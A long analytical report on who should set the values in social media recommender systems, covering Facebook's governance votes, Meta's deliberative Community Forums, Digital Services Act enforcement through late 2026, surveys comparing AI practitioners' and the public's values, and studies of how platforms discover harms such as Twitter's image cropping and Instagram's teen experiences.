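Public decisions can also be more general than a company's repairs. Designers had to discover, define and demote clickbait, then start again with the next problem. A legislature can require platforms to look every year for anything that damages children's mental health and to reduce whatever they find, without knowing in advance what that will be. A platform that doesn't look breaks the law, even if nobody has complained. This addresses the bottleneck in identifying harms more directly than hiring or workshops do.

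### Facebook's votes

Between 2009 and 2012, Facebook held three votes on the documents that set out its users' rights and how it used their data. Each result was binding only if 30% of active users voted, and was otherwise advisory.

Facebook's first vote on its governing documents, in April 2009, needed about 60 million voters. A little over 600,000 took part, according to ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*. About three-quarters of them chose the new documents, the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) reports, and Facebook adopted these despite the turnout. It also said it would consider lowering the threshold, which was still 30% in 2012, according to Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012) and *Our Site Governance Vote* by Schrage (2012), a Facebook vice-president.

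| Vote | Votes cast | Users | Turnout | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Over 600,000 | About 200 million | 0.32% | 75% chose the new documents, and Facebook adopted them |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | About 900 million | 0.04% | Facebook did not follow the result |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | Over 1 billion | 0.07% | 88% chose the old documents, and Facebook adopted the new ones |

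Facebook ended the votes with the documents it adopted in December 2012. DW reported that the company had said it wanted alternatives because so few people took part. Schrage pointed out that Facebook had announced the last vote by email and in people's news feeds. He thought the comment period before the vote had done more good, since users' comments and talks with regulators had led the company to clarify its proposals on privacy controls and sharing data with affiliates.

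These votes were a poor test of running a platform by referendum, although low turnout is a fair objection to the idea. None of the three votes was about ranking, and users had to accept or reject long legal documents whole. They also had good reason to expect that the result wouldn't count. Facebook followed one result that fell below the turnout threshold, when voters agreed with the company, and set aside another when they didn't. Researchers quoted in IT Pro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* had called the first vote "democracy theatre".

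The threshold also gave supporters of a change a reason not to vote. Suppose 25% of users oppose a change and 10% support it. If they all vote, turnout is 35% and the change fails. If the supporters abstain, turnout is 25%, the result is only advisory, and the company can make the change anyway.

A large number of votes doesn't make up for low turnout. People who vote on a data policy probably care more about privacy than most, so 668,872 volunteers can give a misleading picture of a billion users. One reason to choose participants by lot is that a random sample of 1,000 would measure opinion to within about three percentage points, if everyone in it answered.

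### Meta's Community Forums

Ten years after the last vote, Facebook's parent company began asking the public again. Meta describes its Community Forums as an adaptation of citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people study a public question and make recommendations. Most of the forums follow a method called deliberative polling, which Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs with Meta:

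1. Meta chooses a topic that it considers significant, difficult and broader than a single product.
2. Stanford and polling firms recruit a representative sample in each country. People who need a device, an internet connection or childcare get help.
3. Participants answer a survey and read briefing materials, which Meta prepares with Stanford and other experts.
4. They discuss the topic online in groups of 8 to 10, with software as the moderator, and put questions to a panel of experts.
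5. They answer the survey again, and Stanford publishes the results.

Outside advisers also checked the neutrality of the briefing for the 2022 forum on bullying in the metaverse (Meta's virtual-reality worlds), according to Meta's *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022). That forum was by far the largest, with more than 6,300 people from 32 countries. Later forums have dealt with AI. The 2023 forum asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States what principles should guide AI chatbots, and the November 2025 forum asked 503 people in India and the United States about AI agents.

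A deliberative poll surveys participants before and after they discuss an issue, and its main result is the change in their answers. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) gives each country's views on chatbots before and after the discussions. If support for a rule rises from 50% to 65%, the participants may have heard good arguments, but they may also have followed the slant of the briefing or reacted to that week's news. A control group that answers both surveys without joining the discussions can rule out the news as the cause. To test the briefing, organizers could have rival experts write two versions and see whether the groups that read them reach different views.

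Meta's example of a forum's influence is "mute assist", a speech-detection tool it added for people who build virtual worlds on its Horizon platform. Meta says the metaverse forum played a direct role in the tool's addition. The change is real but modest for a process with 6,300 participants, and Meta could easily accept it.

The choice of questions is a more serious weakness. The 2024 forum asked "How should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences to users?", which takes for granted that they should. The surveys may have given participants some way to object, but the wording still puts anyone who would rather have no such agents at a disadvantage. None of the five forums asked what a feed should optimize for. The closest was a 257-person pilot on what Meta should do about misleading climate content.

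BIT, the Behavioural Insights Team, which has run several of the forums, replies that they are feasible, allow informed discussion and produce recommendations that a company can act on. BIT is not a neutral judge, because Meta sponsored its work on them, but the forums do seem to have answered the practical doubts. They still lack independence and binding force. To make them more independent, a regulator or the participants could choose the questions. Meta says only that the results "inform" its decisions. In 2022 it promised to publish a response to the metaverse forum and explain any action it took, which at least lets outsiders compare the forum's results with Meta's actions. Without a firmer commitment, a forum risks being only for show. Meta could promise in advance to adopt any proposal that wins, for example, two-thirds support in the second survey, or to delay the launch in question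 until it has published its reasons for refusing.

### Why considered judgements might be better

Clicks and most surveys record a person's first reaction. The argument for deliberation is that ranking involves tradeoffs most people have never had to think about. A short discussion led many of the students Sonboli and colleagues interviewed to care about fairness to artists and sellers. In a mixed group, a musician can also tell listeners what happens to her income when everyone asks for familiar songs. Deliberation also makes people give reasons to strangers, and "I like it" is a poor reason for a rule that others must live with.

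Deliberation can distort opinion, since confident speakers can sway a group and a one-sided briefing can sway every group. A deeper problem is that people who have studied a question for hours no longer resemble the public they represent. Suppose 40% of the public supports a penalty on hostile posts, but 60% of the participants do by the end. The 40% figure matters if a rule gets its authority from the consent of the people who live under it, and the 60% figure matters if a public decision should reflect what people would want after looking into the question. The 60% figure seems the better guide for designing a rule, but most users never took part in the discussion, and they are entitled to hear the reasons before the rule applies to them.

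People can also reconsider alone by looking back, which is why Stray and colleagues propose that users review a month of their own recommendations. Someone who watched 200 videos in a month, 40 of them about dieting, might honestly have said at the time that she wanted to see each diet video. Shown the total, she might say that 10 would have been plenty. Her answers are consistent, because the first 40 are about single videos and the last is about the pattern. Asking about more single videos would not have revealed that she wanted fewer overall.

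One answer a month is very little data next to thousands of clicks. A platform could handle this as it does other surveys, by training a model to predict the answers. Whoever designs the summary also influences users' answers, since a summary that groups videos by topic will hide a rise in hostility. And a feed can change its users so much that they approve of the result. If an independent body wrote the summary and put it to a random sample of users on every large platform, the answers would at least be comparable and the public would have some evidence to argue about, but people who don't use the platforms would still have no summary to review.

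### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which requires a ranking option without profiling, also gives the public a way to bind the largest companies. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including their algorithms, at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

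Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists the risks, ranging from illegal content to negative effects on human rights, elections, public health, children and mental well-being. Companies must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find, and *Article 35* includes changes to recommender systems among the options. They must also pay for independent audits and publish the results. The Act sets no ranking weights. Legislators decided what platforms must protect, and each company proposes how, so the public does not have to manage a formula that may change every month.

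The Act also calls on companies, in *Recital DSA 90*, to test their assumptions with the groups most affected by the risks and the remedies. "Where appropriate", they should involve representatives of users and of other people the service may affect, through surveys, focus groups or round tables. This could bring in non-users, whom most design projects leave out. But recitals explain a law and do not create duties by themselves, and a company can decide that a round table wouldn't be appropriate. In CDT's *Joint Statement Transparency DSA* (2024), civil society groups asked platforms to report whom they had consulted and how this had influenced their decisions.

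### Enforcement by late 2026

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. By 6 November 2026 it had fined X €120 million, Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million. X's fine was for transparency failures, and Temu and AliExpress run online shops, so none of the fines was for how a social media feed ranks posts.

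Temu's case still matters for the argument about who notices harms, because the European Commission fined the company for not looking for them properly. The Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Temu relied on general information about online retail instead of evidence about its own site, and didn't properly examine how its recommender could spread illegal products. Investigators bought chargers and baby toys from the site and found that a very high share of the chargers failed basic safety tests. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu's remedial plan, which the Commission accepted in October, includes a study of its recommender.

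The Commission's case against TikTok is the closest it has come to regulating the values in a feed. On 6 November 2026 it issued a preliminary finding that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor sufficiently reduced the "rabbit hole" effect, in which a person who watches videos on a subject gets more and more of them. The Commission's concerns included videos about sadness, isolation and body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials call this the first time EU regulators have directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. The officials analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because the harm they were looking for comes from repetition. They concluded that TikTok's methods of varying the feed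 are ineffective and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while.

TikTok had already identified this harm, under the name "Concentrated Content". Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined TikTok's risk report, in which the company rates a wider group of risks, including this one, as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. TikTok supports the lower rating partly with the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the safeguard against repetition applies to videos that break no rule, so counting removals can't show whether it works. Here the law gave outsiders the power to check a company's claim that it had dealt with a harm it already knew about.

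The Commission wants TikTok to rank videos by what users explicitly say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. The KIDS Act, which it proposed in September, would forbid platforms from relying on engagement alone when recommending content to children. Neither step would necessarily prevent rabbit holes. The woman who said yes to 40 diet videos stated her preference each time, so TikTok would also need to ask her about the whole month of videos.

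TikTok can still contest the finding. The Commission opened its first proceedings against the company in February 2024, and nearly three years later it had made no final decision on the feed. Its cases against Meta are no further along. Its July finding about addictive design on Facebook and Instagram, which covers their recommendations, is preliminary, and so is its 3 December finding about scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Regulators are also still unsure what works. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, has published two annual reports on systemic risks without naming any company's measures as good practice.

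### Governments that want to control speech

A public body that can tell a platform to reduce risks to "civic discourse" might use that power against its critics. *Governing platforms through corporate risk management* (Griffin, 2025) describes the values in the Act as vaguely defined and contestable. A government embarrassed by videos of a protest could call the videos a threat to public security, and a cautious company might demote them before being ordered to.

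The Act contains some protection against this. Companies must consider freedom of expression when they choose their measures. The text published by the Council of the EU bars national regulators from taking instructions from their governments. Peers notes that a platform can be banned, in essence, only if it refuses to remove illegal content, and that a court must be involved. Companies can also go to court, as Amazon and Zalando did to challenge their designation as very large platforms. Both lost and have appealed. The protection is weaker for the largest platforms because they answer mainly to the Commission, which is a political body and not an independent regulator.

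The type of rule probably matters more than these procedures. A requirement to follow users' stated wishes favours no party, and a hostile government would struggle to use it against anyone. A requirement to show fewer videos on a particular theme is much easier to abuse. The TikTok case involves both types, since someone had to decide that repeated videos about sadness are dangerous but repeated videos about football are not. In the United States, the Supreme Court's protection of editorial judgement would probably block many rules that target particular themes.

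Regulators can also have blind spots. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* points out that political, business and media elites compete to decide which risks get attention, and that academics, consultants and data scientists supply much of the knowledge behind those decisions. The concern about designers' blind spots applies to these people too. Still, a harm goes unnoticed only if both designers and regulators miss it, and the Act adds a further check by letting individuals and organizations complain to a national regulator.

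### Publics that cross borders

Facebook's users belong to many national publics. If they all voted on one rule for hostile posts, a few populous countries could decide what everyone else sees. If each country had one vote, a user in Malta would have more than a hundred times the voting weight of a user in Germany. Assembly organizers face the same choice when they decide how many participants to draw from each country. The metaverse forum averaged about 200 participants per country, enough to estimate opinion in each one only to within about seven percentage points.

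In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Metaverse Community Forum*, the organizers conclude that global deliberation is "entirely feasible". That answers the objection that it is impractical, but a sample from 32 countries has no more authority over other countries than the nine Kiva borrowers would have had over all the other borrowers.

Each country could settle most questions for itself, since recommenders already apply different rules in different places, as X does with its filter for Brazilian elections. This works badly when a post ranked under one country's rules harms someone in another. It also favours large markets. Nigerians took part in Meta's 2024 forum, but its results don't bind the company. They have no vote for the parliament that passed the Digital Services Act, which does bind Meta, and their own government has much less power than the EU to make Meta comply.

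## Do designers' values differ from the public's?

The argument about designers' moral views depends on survey evidence that designers disagree with the public, but nobody seems to have asked the people who build recommenders and the people who use them the same questions about ranking. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of people who work on AI in general. These surveys show real differences, though not always the ones that critics of technology companies expect.

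### One list of values, three groups of people

Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues made the most direct early comparison in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022). They surveyed a census-matched sample of 743 Americans, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling data) and 175 AI practitioners. After they removed people who failed more than one attention check, 516, 607 and 140 remained.

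The survey covered twelve values, most of them from published guidelines on AI ethics: transparency, fairness, safety, accountability, privacy, autonomy, performance, sustainability, inclusiveness, social good, dignity and solidarity. Participants did three tasks:

1. They picked the five values that matter most for AI systems in general.
2. They rated the importance of single values in particular systems. One system predicted disease for a clinic, one predicted loan repayment for a bank, one matched advertisements to viewers and one recommended films for a streaming company.
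3. They said which of two conflicting values developers should put first, for example whether to collect more sensitive data to make predictions more accurate.

In the first task, 76% of the representative sample picked safety, and more than 60% picked performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners picked safety and performance less often than the sample did, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. Crowdworkers' choices mostly resembled the public's.

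In the second task, practitioners rated most of the values, including fairness, as less important than the public did. They could still pick fairness more often, because someone who rates fairness 4 out of 5 and everything else 3 will pick it, while someone who rates eight values at 5, including fairness, may leave it out. So whether practitioners care more about fairness depends on whether they are asked to choose among values or to rate each one. A ranking rule trades one value against another, so the order of priorities probably matters more for it than the ratings.

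The groups agreed on most of the conflicts in the third task. All three put safety ahead of autonomy and transparency, and privacy was usually chosen over performance. The public split almost evenly between fairness and performance, while practitioners leaned further towards fairness. That difference was not statistically significant once Jakesch and colleagues controlled for politics, education and other traits.

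### What explains the gap

Women made up 40% of the practitioners and 52% of the representative sample, while Black respondents made up 2.2% and 15%. Women and Black respondents tended to rate the values higher, and their under-representation among practitioners explained about 15% of the gap between the practitioners' ratings and the sample's. A company whose staff matched the population by gender and race would therefore still have most of the gap, even if the new staff kept the views they had when hired.

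Politics explained more of the difference on fairness, about 27%. Among practitioners, 52% described themselves as liberal-leaning, compared with 26% of the representative sample. This gives some support to the worry behind Meta's relocation of its review teams to Texas, that staff lean to one side, but most of the difference on fairness must come from something else.

People who reported experiences of discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness above performance, though they were more likely to put it above privacy. This counts against guessing people's priorities from their experiences. It doesn't refute standpoint theory, which is about what people are well placed to notice.

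Familiarity with machine learning made no difference to the ratings either. People familiar with user research rated most of the values higher, perhaps because meeting users changes what people value, or because people who already care about users go into that work.

### How much of this applies to recommenders

The film-streaming system, the closest of the four to a general recommender, drew the lowest ratings. Practitioners rated fairness lower than the public did, but the drop from the bank to the streaming company was about three times as large, so the system's purpose mattered more than who was answering. For films, participants also put performance ahead of fairness.

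People may feel that little is at stake in a list of films. They might answer differently about a feed that can shift their political priorities, but Jakesch and colleagues did not ask about one. The twelve values they studied also leave out entertainment and free expression, which are at issue in many arguments about feeds.

The practitioner sample is the weakest part of the study. Of the 175 practitioners, 156 came from an open call on Twitter and 19 from mailing lists at one large technology company. People who answer a call for a survey on AI ethics may well care more about fairness than their colleagues do. All of the participants were in the United States, and possibly few of the practitioners had ever worked on a recommender. Even a random sample of 140 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

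### Newer surveys

Later surveys have focused more on AI's prospects than on values. Pew Research Center (2025) compared American AI experts with the general public. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 academics and industry practitioners and 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe. The largest survey is *Visions, values, voices* (2025), for which a University College London team questioned AI researchers in the summer of 2024. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of researchers at more than 4,000. Tech Brew (2025) reported how some of their answers compared with those of the British public.

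| View | People who work on AI | Public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% | Pew Research Center |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% | Pew Research Center |
| AI's effect on society is negative today | 46% | 83% | Loakman and Lin |
| Companies may train AI on public data without the copyright holder's consent | 31% | 4% | Loakman and Lin |
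| Companies may train AI on any publicly available data | 25% (industry only) | 20% | Tech Brew |

The first three rows are about expectations, which can differ between people who have the same values. For example, two people who care equally about employment can disagree about whether AI will destroy jobs.

Consent to the use of one's work is closer to a question of values, but the gap on it is 27 percentage points in one survey and 5 in the other. The surveys differ in wording and country, and Loakman and Lin recruited their public sample partly through Reddit and a site where people swap surveys. In the London survey, academics were even more likely than the public to say that companies need a creator's explicit permission, so a sample that mixes academics with industry staff can misrepresent what designers at companies think. Loakman and Lin also point out that practitioners' careers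 may benefit from looser rules, so part of the gap may reflect self-interest rather than moral views.

AI experts and the U.S. public both want more personal control over AI and worry that regulation will fall short, according to Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*.

### How practitioners argue

Surveys record which values people pick, but not whether they apply those values at work. Roberts and Zarrin (2025), in *From Values to Frameworks*, followed up Jakesch and colleagues' survey by interviewing 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents for businesses. Each reasoned aloud through three cases that got harder in stages. In one, software gives more jobs to the workers who perform best, which turns out to favour men, younger people and people without children.

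Most interviewees rarely weighed the twelve values against each other, though Roberts and Zarrin had expected them to. Some asked what the law allowed and what the customer wanted, and treated the software as a neutral tool. "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" asked one software engineer. Others looked for technical safeguards and human review. Only some argued in terms of right and wrong. Most interviewees used the same kind of reasoning across the cases.

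This fits what happened at CarCorp, where nobody explicitly debated the ethics of sorting borrowers. It also means a practitioner's survey answers may be a poor guide to her decisions. Still, leaving a decision to the customer is a choice about whose values should count, and a social media company's customer is usually the advertiser.

Eleven interviews are too few to show how common each way of reasoning is, and nobody else checked how the researchers sorted the answers. The paper quotes an engineering manager as an example of the focus on safeguards, but also describes the same person as consistently focused on the customer.

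### Founders and chief executives

Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, surveyed founders and chief executives of technology companies, who have the power to overrule their engineers. In February 2017 they wrote to 4,245 of them and received 691 responses. They also asked political donors and 1,636 members of the public the same questions.

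Three-quarters of the entrepreneurs supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 82% favoured universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes. But 82% also thought it was too hard to fire workers, and they opposed regulation about as strongly as Republican donors. When asked to choose between four short statements, 60% wanted the government to tax the wealthy for social programmes but not to regulate business tightly, compared with 36% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans in the public.

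Broockman and colleagues tested whether self-interest explained the entrepreneurs' views. They asked half of each group whether Uber's higher fares at busy times were fair, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Among the entrepreneurs, 93% defended Uber and 96% defended the florists, from whom they had nothing to gain. Most Democrats and Republicans in the public thought the florists were being unfair. At Stanford, 57% of computer science students chose the combination of redistribution and light regulation, compared with 39% of biology students, so people seem to hold some of these views before they enter the industry.

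People who trust markets this much might also be more willing to treat clicks as a fair measure of what users want, and less willing to accept that a legislature should decide. Broockman and colleagues asked about neither. Their survey is also nearly ten years old, and most of the companies were small start-ups. But it suggests that technology's leaders and the public may differ most over who should make the rules, which a survey about fairness and privacy would not measure.

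### People who label the examples

Labellers' views influence rankings through the classifiers they help train. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), 828 Americans labelled 6,822 posts about eight groups, including women, Muslims and Asian people. For each post, three members of the group it was about and three outsiders rated how toxic it would be to that group.

Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where insiders saw none, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ people and Jewish people. In posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that insiders saw. A company that relied on outsiders would therefore overlook abuse of some groups and suppress harmless posts about others, including posts by members of those groups.

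Not all of the 27.5% is due to identity, since two panels of three people from the same group would also sometimes disagree. Labellers agreed only modestly, scoring between 0.30 and 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Another limitation is that a language model wrote the posts. But the choice of labellers clearly affects the software. Existing moderation tools matched the insiders' verdicts only 63.6% of the time on average, and a model that Suvarna and colleagues trained on insiders' labels outperformed every tool they tested.

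Studies disagree about how much labellers' identity affects their labels. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that labellers' ethnicity and gender consistently polarize toxicity labels. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which covers posts about US elections, finds that demographic effects are generally small and that political ideology has the strongest effect. *Who and What?* (2026) reports that only two traits of labellers held up in every test: whether they minded seeing the post and whether they wanted it removed. Those attitudes are so close to calling a post toxic that they don't explain why one person minds a post and another doesn't.

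### Whether the difference reaches the product

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on whether it matters who writes the code. About 400 engineers each built a model to predict people's maths scores from their job applications. The researchers randomly gave some engineers training data that represented the population, and gave the rest data with realistic gaps.

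Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. The researchers found no evidence that women, minority engineers or engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code. But two men's errors tended to resemble each other, so averaging a man's model with a woman's improved the predictions. So a mixed team can make better predictions even if none of its members is less biased than the others.

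But these engineers all had the same objective and a correct answer to aim for. The designers of a recommender choose the objective, and Cowgill and colleagues' experiment didn't test that choice.

The political views of a company's staff don't necessarily carry over into its ranking algorithm. Broockman and colleagues note that donations from employees of technology companies have long favoured Democrats. Yet *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) found, before Elon Musk's takeover, that Twitter's ranking favoured the political right in six of the seven countries whose politicians it compared. If employees' views had any effect on the ranking, something else outweighed it.

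There is better evidence about Twitter's owner, Elon Musk. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the feeds that Milli and colleagues collected in February 2023. Of 376 participants, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, 94 had a post by Musk in their chronological feed and 179 had one in their algorithmic feed. Right-leaning accounts also gained visibility in the algorithmic feed, but that gain disappeared once the researchers controlled for verification, how agitating an account's posts were, and whether Musk had replied to or reposted it. Musk's attention was associated with a larger audience, whatever he intended. The data cover the days when Twitter reportedly multiplied the scores of his posts, which may explain part of his own reach.

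King's College London's *Study examines impact of billionaire's social media acquisition on political views* (2026) describes a survey of more than 8,000 Americans by Theo Serlin and Chenoa Yorgason. After Musk took over Twitter, its regular users moved modestly to the right relative to non-users, particularly on race and economic fairness. Their views on climate change, where Musk is less conservative, hardly moved. This pattern fits a tilt towards Musk's opinions better than a general tilt towards provocative content. But liberals were more likely to leave, which would have changed what the remaining users saw even if the ranking had stayed the same.

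### A study that could settle it

Comparing the feeds of rival companies would not isolate designers' values. The same problem arises with chatbots. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) found that chatbots from different regions gave different moral assessments of the same political figures, but their makers also differ in training data, markets and the laws they obey.

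A better study would have many teams build a feed from the same posts and the same predictions. First, the designers and a sample of users would answer questions about tradeoffs, such as how many comments they would give up to cut hostile posts by a tenth. The researchers would group designers with similar answers and similar experience into teams, and let each team choose its own objective, labelling instructions and weights. They could then measure the values in each feed with a model like the one Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used to score posts. If the teams that minded hostility most built the least hostile feeds, that would show that designers' values affect the product.

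Half of the teams, chosen at random, would also have to keep the number of comments from falling. If these teams' feeds were similar regardless of what their designers valued, the commercial target would matter more than who the designers were.

A platform could run a simpler version itself by randomly assigning proposed changes to launch reviewers whose values it had already surveyed. To detect a difference of ten percentage points in how often two groups of reviewers approve a change, it would need about 400 decisions from each group (16 × (0.5 ÷ 0.1)²). Every reviewer would need the same forecast of a change's effects, so that they would disagree only about whether those effects were worth having.

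## Who notices harms, and which harms go unnoticed?

Launch reviewers can all miss a harm if the forecast they share of a change's effects leaves it out. The argument that designers fix the problems they can see implies that reviewers often miss harms, mostly harms to people unlike the designers. Documented cases can partly test this argument. Ignorance was probably the cause if a company fixed a problem soon after hearing about it, but more information would not have helped if the problem remains after the company has known about it for years.

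### How product teams find out

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 large companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners. They asked about software that treats groups of people differently in ways that may be undesirable. Four of the interviewees worked on recommenders, and the rest worked on products such as chatbots, translation and web search.

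Interviewees often said their teams discovered serious problems only when customers or the press complained. An engineer who worked on image classification said a team finds out "if someone raises hell online". In the survey, 51% said it was at least "very" accurate that serious issues often come to light only after release, even when the team has run user studies.

Those studies miss some harms partly because they are small. A researcher on a chatbot team said that hers had 8 or 10 participants at a time. If a problem affects 2% of users, the chance that a group of 10 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Some teams also meet to imagine everything that could go wrong, but they miss any problem that no member thinks of.

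A team's blind spots can slow its efforts to fix a harm as well as to notice it. One developer worked on software that recognized celebrities from some countries but routinely misidentified those from others. The team knew about the problem because many customers had complained. To fix it, the team needed more photographs of, for example, Taiwanese celebrities. The developer said of Beyoncé, "I know what she looks like," but nobody on the team could tell whether a photograph of a Taiwanese celebrity showed the right person.

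Other answers suggest that ignorance is only part of the explanation, and that some teams suspect problems but don't look for them. About half of the respondents who were asked said their team had never found a fairness problem, yet 80% of them suspected there might be some. Asked how much their team prioritized fairness, 36% of respondents said "not at all" and 21% said "a lot" or "a great deal".

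Holstein and colleagues recruited partly from teams whose products had already received bad press, so their findings probably overstate how often teams discover problems through the press. Their survey is also eight years old, but the design process that Ekstrand and colleagues described in 2025 would miss such problems just as easily.

### Audits led by users

Users sometimes test a system themselves. Someone posts an odd result, and others try to reproduce it with different accounts or pictures. If the pattern holds, they have evidence to show the company. Millions of people using a product will run into combinations that no test team would have tried.

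In September 2020, Twitter users began posting photographs that each showed a light-skinned and a dark-skinned person. Twitter cropped large pictures to fit the timeline, and the crops seemed to favour the lighter face. The software predicted which point in a picture would draw people's eyes and cropped around it. Like ranking, this kind of cropping involves a choice about what people see.

Posts like these are weak evidence of bias on their own. Suppose a cropper is perfectly fair and 1,000 people each test it on one picture. It will pick the lighter face about 500 times. If only the people who got that result post it, everyone else will see about 500 apparent examples of bias and no counterexamples.

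One user therefore ran 92 trials with a standard set of photographs. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) report in *Image Cropping on Twitter* that this test favoured Black faces over white ones, the opposite of the original complaint. A test of that size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it could easily have missed a moderate bias in either direction.

Yee and her co-authors, who worked at Twitter, then ran a much larger test. They sorted photographs of celebrities into four groups by race and gender, and joined 10,000 random pairs side by side for each pairing of groups. The software chose women more often than men and, less strongly, white people more often than Black people. It chose a white woman over a Black man 63.5% of the time.

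The two tests may not contradict each other. The user's pictures had white backgrounds, while most of the celebrity photographs had dark ones, against which light skin stands out more. When the researchers scored each photograph separately instead of joining them, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. They call the explanation based on backgrounds speculative, but it illustrates how much an audit's result can depend on the pictures used.

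Twitter had collected its test photographs by November 2020, and in May 2021 its researchers recommended dropping this kind of cropping and giving users more control. This fairly quick response fits the idea that its designers had not seen the problem. It also fits the commercial explanation, since the publicity was bad and a different way of cropping was unlikely to cost much advertising revenue.

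User-led audits work best when one person can see the harm on one screen. Anyone could upload two faces and look at the result. But a user whose feed has become angrier can't compare it with the feed she would otherwise have had. To find such harms, someone would have to organize volunteers to pool their feeds, as Milli and colleagues did with 806 Twitter users.

### What user reports leave out

Arturo Bejar ran the group responsible for user safety at Facebook from 2009 to 2015. After he left, his teenage daughter and her friends began receiving unwanted sexual advances on Instagram, which Facebook (now Meta) owns. He went back as a consultant in 2019 to find out why. As we would expect from the argument about social circles, a senior engineer began looking into a harm because it had reached his own family. Yet Instagram's researchers had already gathered troubling evidence about young teenagers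 before he returned.

In October 2021, Arturo Bejar emailed Mark Zuckerberg and other executives about bad experiences on Instagram. He wrote that 51% of users had one in any given week, that 1% of those people reported it, and that 2% of those who reported it got the content taken down (*Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, 2023). At those rates, out of a million users, 510,000 would have a bad experience in a week, 5,100 would report it and 102 would get the content removed, so a company that counted only reports would see one case in a hundred.

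People have good reasons not to report harms. The form may have no category that fits, and reporting may not help. When Bejar ran Facebook's safety tools, well over 90% of the issues people reported broke no rule. In half of the cases that teenagers described as most intense, the content looked harmless to an outsider. His team worked with teenagers to rewrite the form in their own words, and offered help suited to the problem they described. The share of 13- and 14-year-olds who completed the form rose from 11% to 82%. The earlier form had missed problems that these teenagers were willing to describe.

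Meta usually measured harm by "prevalence". Anchorage Daily News' *As Meta chased younger users for Facebook and Instagram* (2023) explains this as the percentage of all views that are of rule-breaking content. Suppose 1,000 teenagers each look at 2,000 posts a week, and 130 of them see one cruel post about themselves. Prevalence is then 130 out of 2 million views, or 0.0065%, even though 13% of the teenagers were hurt, and it is zero if the posts don't break any rules.

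### Asking a random sample

A survey avoids both problems by asking people who would never file a report, and by asking what happened to them instead of whether it broke a rule. Instagram (2024), a set of internal slides filed in court, describes how the company did this in the summer of 2021:

1. Researchers drew up a list of 22 possible problems, from bullying to app crashes, using what users had already told the company through its various channels.
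2. They asked a random sample of users about five of the 22, chosen at random for each person, and whether each had happened in the past seven days.
3. If someone said yes to any of the five, the survey picked one of those and asked where it happened, how it felt and what the person did next.
4. The researchers put most of the same questions to a group of users who had not received the well-being team's recent changes, so that they could tell whether the changes had helped.

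Just over half of the respondents (51.6%) had experienced at least one of the five problems in the survey. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts, while more boys than girls had been bullied (14.4% against 8.6%). User reports would hardly reveal how many girls feel worse about themselves, because the posts that cause this, such as a stranger's holiday photographs, can be within the rules. The most common response to a bad experience was to block or mute the account, which solves one person's problem without telling the company what it was.

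Repeating the survey would show whether problems were growing and whether the remedies worked. The 2021 round was large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point between users who had received the changes and those who had not. Users who had received them were less likely to have seen violent images that bothered them, but more likely to worry about how Instagram used their data. Instagram's researchers planned a second version of the survey for that December.

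Such a survey can still miss a harm that has no name, because its list of harms comes from earlier complaints. It also leaves out non-users. Many of the problems it finds are ones that better ranking would not solve. For example, 68.6% of the people who had received unwanted sexual advances said it had happened in private messages.

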